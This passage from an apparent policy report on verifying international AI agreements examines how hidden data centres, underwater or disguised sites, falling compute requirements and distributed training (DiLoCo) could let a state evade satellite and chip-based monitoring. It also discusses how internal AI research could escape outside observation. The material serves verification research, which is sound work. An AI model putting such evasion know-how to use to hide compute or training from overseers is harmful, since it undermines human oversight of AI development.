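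The main empirical support for the floor is a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier, a program that judges from satellite images whether a building is a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. It missed only four, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster. If those were all the small facilities in the sample, it contained none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites can't be detected, because a classifier that caught half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

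The perfect score above 10 megawatts also needs some caution. Epoch reports that Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. A classifier that finds every data centre may also wrongly flag other buildings. If it flagged 0.1% of a million other industrial buildings, analysts would have a thousand false leads to check.

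Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt detection floor rests on a single piece of open research, which shows that detection is possible at that level but not that it is impossible below it. They also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Because the floor is measured in power, the amount of compute that fits beneath it depends on the chips. Ten megawatts would support nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2, but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's.

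### How long a run would take below the floor

Whether the floor is low enough depends on what a developer could do with a site that small. An H100 can theoretically perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers have commonly used for training. The share of that speed a training run achieves in practice is called utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. At that utilisation, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

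Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may have used more. The table shows how long runs of different sizes would take at 40% utilisation.

| Size of the training run | 1,000 H100s (about 1 MW) | 10,000 H100s (about 10 MW) | 100,000 H100s (about 100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
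| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Epoch believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. If utilisation stayed the same, that would halve every figure in the table. A run the size of Grok 4's would then take two years on 10,000 chips and about ten weeks on 100,000.

Hiding a frontier-scale run at a single site below the 10-megawatt floor is therefore impractical. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest runs would be 25 times bigger after two years and about 600 times bigger after four, so a hidden project that took that long would be far behind by the time it finished. Completing the run in six months would take between 40,000 and 80,000 H100s, depending on the number format, and a site with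 that many would draw at least 40 to 80 megawatts, four to eight times the floor.

Smaller runs are harder to detect, because a site at the detection floor could complete 10^25 FLOP in a month. Some proposed treaties would forbid runs of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ceiling on training compute for four proposals, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Satellites could help a great deal to enforce the two highest ceilings. A thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed the 10^24 ceiling in a month, so the parties would have to rely on other measures there, such as chip registries and inspections.

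These calculations assume the whole run takes place at one site and that a dangerous model needs about as much compute as today's largest models. A developer might split the run between several sites, each below the floor. The compute needed to reach a given capability has also been falling. Either could make a secret project practical at sites that satellites would miss.

### Deliberate concealment

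The estimate of 10 megawatts applies to a site that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, an observer cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Some evidence is easier to suppress than the rest. For example, electricity companies have no record of a site that generates its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that researchers have studied concealment very little and that the uncertainty is large.

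They also use chip sales to set a limit on hidden capacity. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch has not traced to a company, they expect that investigators could trace most, leaving around a million as the upper limit for any hidden cluster. That limit is too loose to be reassuring, since a million H100s could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks. But a cluster that large would be comparable to the Abilene site, which draws more than 800 megawatts. The difficulty of hiding such a building limits a secret cluster more than the supply of chips does, so a site perhaps a tenth the size is a more realistic concern.

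Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial underwater data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. It estimates that this would require 150 to 200 megawatts, including power for the servers and network around the chips.

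Power and cooling proved manageable, but maintenance is a severe obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians in an ordinary data centre can replace a failed connection by hand, but the operator of a sealed capsule can't do so until it raises the capsule. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could overcome this, at great expense and with long delays, and only if it cared more about secrecy than efficiency.

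They also found that outsiders would have trouble detecting an underwater cluster once it was running. At the depth of today's commercial installations, the sea would usually disperse the heat before satellites could distinguish it from natural variation. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, often inside the other state's territorial waters, and the hum of electrical equipment alone would not distinguish a data centre from a wind farm or a pumping station. Observers would have a better chance during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, the nearest equivalent to the pressure vessels required, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Repeated maintenance visits might also reveal the site.

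Teague and colleagues think evaders are more likely to use underground sites, or data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings, than underwater ones. Both would be easier to maintain, and their construction attracts less attention, though they may be easier to detect once they are running. Neither study estimates how likely an intelligence agency would be to find a disguised site of, say, 50 megawatts. That probability matters more to deterrence than whether anyone could hide a data centre underwater.

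### What runs inside

Even an observer who has found every data centre will not know what each one is doing. In AI Frontiers, Arnold imagined the United States seeing China stockpile high-end chips and concluding that China was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington might then activate its sabotage plans. American analysts could make this mistake even with an accurate count of the chips.

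In a similar case a year later, TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia, as part of a project that could eventually draw a gigawatt. People familiar with the plan said that DeepSeek intended to use the chips for inference, to answer users' questions, and had no current plans to train models on them. By the conversion Epoch applies to the same type of chip at Horinger, they would amount to roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents, enough on paper to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in three to six months. The United States could follow the construction by satellite from beginning to end without learning whether DeepSeek had decided to train models there after all.

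Turning fans show little more than that the computers are on. The network traffic that distinguishes a large training run passes between the chips inside the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that outsiders cannot see it. Traffic to and from the outside world, such as data downloads, is modest and intermittent. An analyst could look for indirect signs instead. A national cloud service ought to have customers, published prices and government contracts, so their absence would be suspicious. But a company that has all of these could still serve customers with some of its chips and train a model on the rest.

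An observer often cannot tell who is using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, but marks the identification of Google DeepMind as the user as "speculative", even though the site is in the United States, has public permits, and belongs to a company that reports to investors.

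## Why computing power is a weakening guide to capability

An observer who knew who was using a data centre's chips, and for what, could still misjudge how capable the resulting model was, because developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, yet it scores substantially higher on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates from that comparison that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

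### Where the extra capability comes from

Developers can now get more capability from the same amount of compute, partly because training methods have improved. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which soon replaced an older design called the LSTM. In 2022 another group showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that training smaller models on more text gave better results for the same compute. Developers have also improved the text itself, and now filter web pages heavily and add synthetic data, which is training text written by other AI models. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most of the progress that researchers usually credit to algorithms.

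A training run that uses a better method looks the same from outside as any other run of the same size. An agency might notice the spending on training data, since Surge AI, which sells it, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. But the agency could not tell from the spending how much the data improved the model.

Post-training can add a lot of capability with little compute. In Epoch AI's survey of the literature, a single post-training technique usually improves performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. To an outside observer, chips doing post-training look much like chips serving customers. One of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list sets a separate ceiling for post-training of 10^23 FLOP, which a thousand H100s could reach in about three days.

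A developer can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Reasoning models do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. To an outside observer, this too would look like the developer serving its customers as usual.

Finally, a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. An analyst who measured only the second training run would underestimate the resulting model, because most of the compute went into training the stronger one. The company that runs the stronger model might notice an unusual volume of queries, which satellites can't detect. But if the stronger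 model is available to download, the developer can run it privately and the company won't see the queries either.

### How fast the requirement is falling

Researchers usually express these gains as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 9 units to train today would take 3 next year and 1 the year after.

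The figure of three times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It starts from a formula for a model's loss L, which is the error it makes in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. To represent progress, the researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a recent model is treated as larger and trained on more data than an older one with the same N and D. They fitted these growth rates to models from 2012 to 2023. The analysis covers only pre-training and assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could seriously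 distort the result.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained by the same recipe gives an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But this factor depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models in three families. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress,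 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. Aaron Scher looked at models released between 2023 and 2025 and measured how fast the least compute needed to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks fell. He repeated this for a set of score levels. The median result was a fall by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most gave a factor of about 60.

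Estimates for individual levels range from a twofold fall each year to a 30,000-fold fall. A critic commenting on the full post suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had driven the result because their developers had used so much compute to train them. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44. Two other objections are harder to test. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models earn part of their score through extra computation at inference, which the method does not count. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the index with reasoning and 41 without it. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other research, is a 20-fold fall each year. Scher and the critic disagreed less about the rate than about the method, since the critic's forecast for the following year implied a roughly 13-fold fall.

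Later estimates still differ. Epoch AI's essay, written with knowledge of MIRI's result, gives a guess of a factor of about 10 a year and says the evidence "looks pretty shoddy". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) arrives at about 2.5 by combining three estimates for training with one for inference, based on the compute a finished model needs to reach a fixed score on a science test.

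| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute at the frontier, without distilled models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI (December 2025) | Catching up with a known result, 2023–2025 | 16–60× from the data, 20× overall | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI | All training compute, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
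| Tadepalli (October 2026) | Inference and training combined | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates implying that the computing power needed for a given level of capability halves every six to eight months: one from Epoch AI, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and one from *Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and others. Epoch's figure concerns the compute used for training, whereas *Price of Progress* examines the cost of running finished models, so neither confirms the other.

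### What this does to a compute threshold

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest run Epoch AI knows of. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a run one-fiftieth the size, at 10^25 FLOP, could produce the same capability after ln 50 / ln 3 years, or about 3.6 years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
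|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 6× | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 16× | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 60× | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A site at the 10-megawatt detection floor could complete 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and a site a tenth that size could complete 10^24. A state that set its red line at the largest runs would therefore have between one and four years before a rival could repeat the result at a site that satellites might miss. It could keep lowering the line, but each reduction would cover more buildings that are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, governments might have time to negotiate a schedule of reductions, but if it falls 60-fold, the threshold could be out of date before they finish.

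The calculation assumes that a gain measured on large runs applies equally to small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate was that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that the others in the literature added less than another tenfold, so small models had become at most 100 times more efficient.

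The researchers attribute most of the difference to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Epoch AI estimates from their data that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If future innovations follow the same pattern, a small secret project would gain less from them than a large open one, and thresholds would erode more slowly than the table suggests. It is unclear how much more slowly, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated only to 10^23, a hundredth of the 10^25 run in the table.

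### Catching up and going first

The fastest rates in the table apply to followers. Once one developer has produced a result, others know that it is possible, may learn how it was done and can train on the first model's outputs. For example, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

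A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to reproduce a known capability, but by itself it can't produce a capability that the stronger model lacks. Progress at the frontier is also harder to measure. To know how much of it came from better methods, researchers would have to know what the old methods could have achieved with today's compute. Nobody has run that experiment, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models, as Ho and colleagues did with Llama.

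MAIM mainly concerns the first state to reach superintelligence. A compute threshold might stay useful against that state for longer than a rate of 60 times a year implies, because the state would have no earlier example to follow. The threshold would be much less useful for stopping a second state from repeating the result a year or two later. Fast catch-up also weakens the premise that the first state would keep a monopoly, unless it used its lead to stop the others.

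### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, calls R1 a prime example of an advance that an observer would miss by watching only chips and data centres. DeepSeek spent considerably less than American developers and needed much less infrastructure, which it attributed partly to its algorithms.

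Much of the work was already public. In December 2024 DeepSeek had published a technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. The report gave the number of chips and put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Almost a year before releasing R1, DeepSeek had described R1's reinforcement-learning method in a paper on mathematics. The main new result in the R1 paper was a version of the model that learned to reason at length from rewards for correct answers, without first being trained on worked examples.

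The public evidence of surprise in Washington is second-hand. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which wrote that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The publication took this as a sign that the intelligence agencies had not warned them. But the officials' statements do not establish what analysts had written, and Arnold says only that R1 "possibly" shocked the intelligence community.

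It is also debatable whether R1 should have surprised anyone following compute. Epoch AI finds DeepSeek's success "less of a mystery" if software improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. Even if software improved tenfold a year, the compute required for the same capability would only have halved in the four months between o1 and R1, so ordinary progress can explain only part of a large gap in training compute. But there is no good public estimate of o1's training compute, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was. If American analysts did miss R1, they could have learned more from DeepSeek's papers than from a search for hidden data centres.

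### Why research leaves few traces

DeepSeek published its methods, but a project that wanted to avoid sabotage probably would not. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce a ban on research that advances frontier AI. Scher finds that chips and data centres are the only input to such research with a notable physical footprint, and that early experiments need very few chips. He cites *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. He also co-wrote the strictest treaty proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's list, and even that proposal would begin monitoring at 16 H100s.

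Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a developer has to test them with far more compute before relying on them. These larger tests are easier to detect than the small experiments, so an agency might notice them, though not the idea behind them.

Researchers may be easier to follow. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for an intelligence service to watch the most important ones. They change jobs, talk to colleagues and keep records of their experiments, and some might be willing to inform on a secret project. He rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the most promising ways to find a secret project. As AI systems take over more of the research, there will be fewer people to watch, and copies of an AI researcher will not leave signs such as job changes. Smaller models can also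 run on consumer hardware. A secret project could eventually need little besides compute, which would make finding its chips more important.

### What hardware still reveals

Growth in compute still accounts for a large part of AI progress. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that better methods alone would have contributed about 0.3 units. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons. Both estimates suggest that roughly half of the progress came from additional compute. The uncertainty is wide, since Ho and colleagues' range for better methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

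Better methods also make large clusters more valuable. A developer that learns to get ten times as much from each chip can apply the method to all its chips, and a rival with a hundredth as many will still be behind unless its own methods are much better. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute the most. Chip counts are therefore more useful for ruling out that a rival is close than for showing that it is.

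Daley defends training compute as a warning sign in the near term because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. He does not expect it to remain a good proxy for capability permanently. Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is already a reason for caution.

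A government could instead track the test scores of the models its rival releases. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months under realistic conditions. But in simulations without an acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time, on average. They recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation. The method also works only for models that outsiders can test, so it would miss one that a laboratory kept for its own research.

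Compute might be least informative during an intelligence recursion. Tadepalli models a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. For this to happen, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of compute. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling multiplies that amount by 2.1, only just above the required factor of 2. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against treating that figure as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty by far was the rate of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ widely.

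His model leaves out the compute needed to train new models and test ideas. Epoch AI's essay predicts that those needs will be a serious bottleneck, though not one strong enough to rule out an intelligence explosion. If the bottleneck is strong, a state attempting recursive self-improvement would have to keep adding chips, and its rivals could see the new data centres being built. If it is weak, the data centres might look the same from one month to the next while the AI inside them improved rapidly.

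## Many laboratories, many sites and distributed training

A government watching data centres also has to know which of them belong to the project it fears. The decentralised development that Arnold warned of in AI Frontiers could mean three things. Several developers may be competing, which gives an agency more targets. A single developer may work at many sites, some of them rented or abroad, which makes it harder to tell who is running the project and on whose territory. Or a developer may train one model across distant sites, so that an observer can't tell how large the run is from any single site.

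### Competing developers

Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models and several more in allied European countries, such as Mistral in France. He doesn't list the American laboratories or say how capable a model has to be to qualify as frontier. He gives no number for China, where DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu all develop large models.

Each extra target an agency watches adds a chance of error. Suppose the agency had a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that a given laboratory was close to superintelligence. If its errors were independent, watching twelve laboratories would give it a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

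But the agency does not have to watch all twelve equally. Few developers own or rent enough chips to match Grok 4's training run within a few months. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so the agency could start with them and the largest customers renting their chips. A small laboratory might still find the decisive idea, but it would probably need one of those companies' clusters to use it at full scale.

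### Rented and foreign sites

Epoch AI's catalogue lists Amazon as the owner of the chips at New Carlisle, one of the largest American sites, while Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calls it "Anthropic's New Carlisle site". Both can be right, because Anthropic rents most of its compute. An agency that tracked only Amazon's purchases would count the chips correctly but could attribute them to the wrong developer.

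Renting computing power abroad involves another government. If a Chinese developer trained a model in a third country, on a local cloud company's chips, sabotage would damage property in a country with no part in the rivalry. But Washington could ask that country's government for the cloud company's records, which it could hardly ask of Beijing. Some foreign sites may therefore be easier to learn about than domestic ones but harder to attack.

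### Why training needs fast links

When a developer trains a model on thousands of chips, each group of chips usually works on its own copy of the model. Each group processes a different portion of the training text and calculates gradients, which are the changes to the model's parameters that would reduce its errors. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy before the next batch of text. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update each other several times a second. Faster groups have to wait for slower ones, and one failure can stop every group.

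*Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, lists three assumptions behind this method: fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware that one operator owns. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for it. Epoch AI calculates that with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each update of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

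A rich company can lay its own fibre between sites. Other developers have to communicate less, and the best-known way to do so is DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and others published in 2023. Each of M sites trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps without consulting the others. The sites then average how far their copies have moved:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Here θ_old is the set of parameters all the sites shared at the last synchronisation, and θ_m is the set site m has now. The sites treat Δ as one large gradient, use it to update the shared model, and resume training from the result. If they synchronise every 500 steps, they need about one five-hundredth of the bandwidth, and Epoch AI reports that this reduces performance only slightly. Developers can reduce bandwidth further by rounding the numbers they send or by sending only the largest changes.

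Distributed training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the pattern held, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a centralised run to reach the same performance.

Google's latest version also removes the waiting. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let each group of chips carry on while a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. They used eight groups to train models of up to 9 billion parameters, which scored about as well as models trained in the usual way (an average of 69.8 against 70.1 on text in one comparison). That gap is within the noise of such tests, so a modest loss of efficiency could go undetected.

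Those experiments mostly simulated the difficulties of scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports a test over real distances, in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. However, frontier models can be more than a hundred times larger than the model in this test.

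The method could also make a training run harder to stop by sabotage. In the simulations, training continued when a whole group of chips failed, and the group rejoined later. Disabling one of eight equal sites would therefore remove an eighth of the computing power without stopping the run, although the simulations covered hardware faults and not deliberate attacks.

### The largest distributed runs

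*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across their own clusters from communities that pool chips over the internet. The companies have probably done the larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data-centre buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Google has not published Gemini 2.5's training compute, so outsiders may not know the size of the largest distributed run.

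The communities do publish their figures. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). The table applies this rule to three training runs conducted over the internet and, for comparison, to a model that Meta trained in the usual way. The scores are from MMLU, a knowledge test.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
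|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Centralised | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest training run yet over globally distributed compute. Participants synchronised every 30 steps, compressed their updates more than 146-fold, and could join or leave at any time. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, reports about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, or 160 chips in all. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, perhaps counting everyone who took part at any stage.

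Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and Clark considers Covenant-72B a bit old-fashioned for 2026. Consilience was trained with more than half as much compute as Covenant-72B but scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a test with four answer choices per question. An observer who knew only how much compute was used would have badly misjudged the capability of at least one of these models.

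Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could train at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second. At that rate, it could train Covenant-72B in under half an hour.

The gap between internet training runs and frontier runs could narrow. Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs fivefold. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this within the decade, because it doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips. A network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. AI hardware worth as much as the whole Bitcoin network could perform 3 × 10^27, but Bitcoin miners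 earn money from their machines.

Growth has not been steady either. BlockEden.xyz reported in April 2026 that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a trillion-parameter run. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model from the network's successor project, has 10 billion parameters.

Runs of this kind are also hard to keep secret. Anyone with the right chips could join the Covenant run and see where the other participants stored their updates, so a foreign agency could have watched the whole run by taking part in it.

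### The growth of single sites

The largest developers have meanwhile kept enlarging their campuses. In 2025, Epoch AI described Stargate Abilene as a 240-megawatt site. The site now has 824 megawatts of IT power, and two other American sites have passed a gigawatt. The data-centre company Crusoe says a 1.8-gigawatt site it is building in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 gigawatts.

Epoch AI argues that one large campus is preferable because it has fewer network links that can fail, needs simpler engineering and permits from fewer authorities, and can run any future training method that depends on fast links. The main reason to split training across sites is electricity, because American utilities struggle to supply several gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to secure the largest sites they can and to link them when a cluster has to exceed about 10 gigawatts.

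Even if training were split across many sites, the sites would be conspicuous. Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt cluster of 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Satellite detection becomes difficult at 10 megawatts, and the smallest site would have 300.

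Satellites could find all 23 sites without showing whether they were working on the same model. An analyst who assumed the sites were separate would underestimate the largest possible training run more than tenfold, while one who assumed they were linked might mistake an ordinary cloud business for a bid for superintelligence. To tell the difference, an agency would need to know what fibre connected the sites and how much traffic it carried.

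Hendrycks and colleagues treat decentralisation as a problem for the far future, when they expect AI-assisted verification to help. Arnold objects that such tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. A deterring state has most reason to fear the project closest to superintelligence. For that project, the concentration of chips currently matters more than distributed training, because the project will probably need more compute than its competitors and the largest clusters are at a few sites that are easy to see by satellite.

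That could change if states began to threaten those sites. Developers build large campuses for convenience and have so far had little reason to fear an attack on one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect large training runs to stay in a few large data centres unless governments restrict them. Under a ban, they expect violators to turn to covert distributed training, which is one reason they would rather track chips than search for buildings. A credible threat of sabotage would give developers a similar reason to disperse, so MAIM could gradually make the sites it targets harder to observe.

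An intelligence recursion may also depend less on a single site than pre-training does. Copies of an AI researcher could work in separate data centres, much as human researchers work in separate offices. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the best, is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. For INTELLECT-2, the developer Prime Intellect collected answers from more than 800 machines or clusters, and generating them took four times as much compute as the training. An agency might identify the campus where a developer pre-trained its model and still not know where most of the later research was running.

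### Watching American and Chinese developers

Public records make American data centres easier to study than Chinese ones. Chinese models, however, are often easier to study than American ones because leading Chinese firms increasingly release them openly, as Arnold notes, so anyone can download and test them. DeepSeek has also published details of how it trained V3.

The United States has open projects too, but they are much smaller than the country's leading AI projects. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run whose code, experiments and training logs are all public. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters at a time and will train on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and about a two-hundredth of the total for Grok 4.

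Open weights show only the models a developer has chosen to release. An American agency that relied on Chinese releases might follow the public competition closely but miss the project it most needed to find.

Arnold also writes that leading Chinese firms have close ties to the government and must assist it whenever it asks. He concludes that their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. The same ties could make it difficult to tell a commercial project from a state one, since the government might use several companies' chips and staff without creating a new organisation. These ties could also help an observer, because a single source in a ministry might know about several companies. Arnold's view that China has the easier task is a plausible judgement, but he gives no example of the Chinese government taking over or combining frontier projects, and he does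 not compare the two countries' intelligence services in any detail.

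## Secrecy inside laboratories and the limits of espionage

Much of the information a rival most needs is available only inside a laboratory, including details of models still in training, internal test results, plans, and the research that staff hand over to AI systems. An intelligence recursion could run for months on models that nobody outside the company had used. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.

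### Unreleased models

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. A month earlier, it had used the same model for a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so mathematicians abroad could test those results without trusting OpenAI. But an analyst cannot tell from a correct proof how much computation it took, how many attempts failed, or whether the model is as good at AI research as at mathematics.

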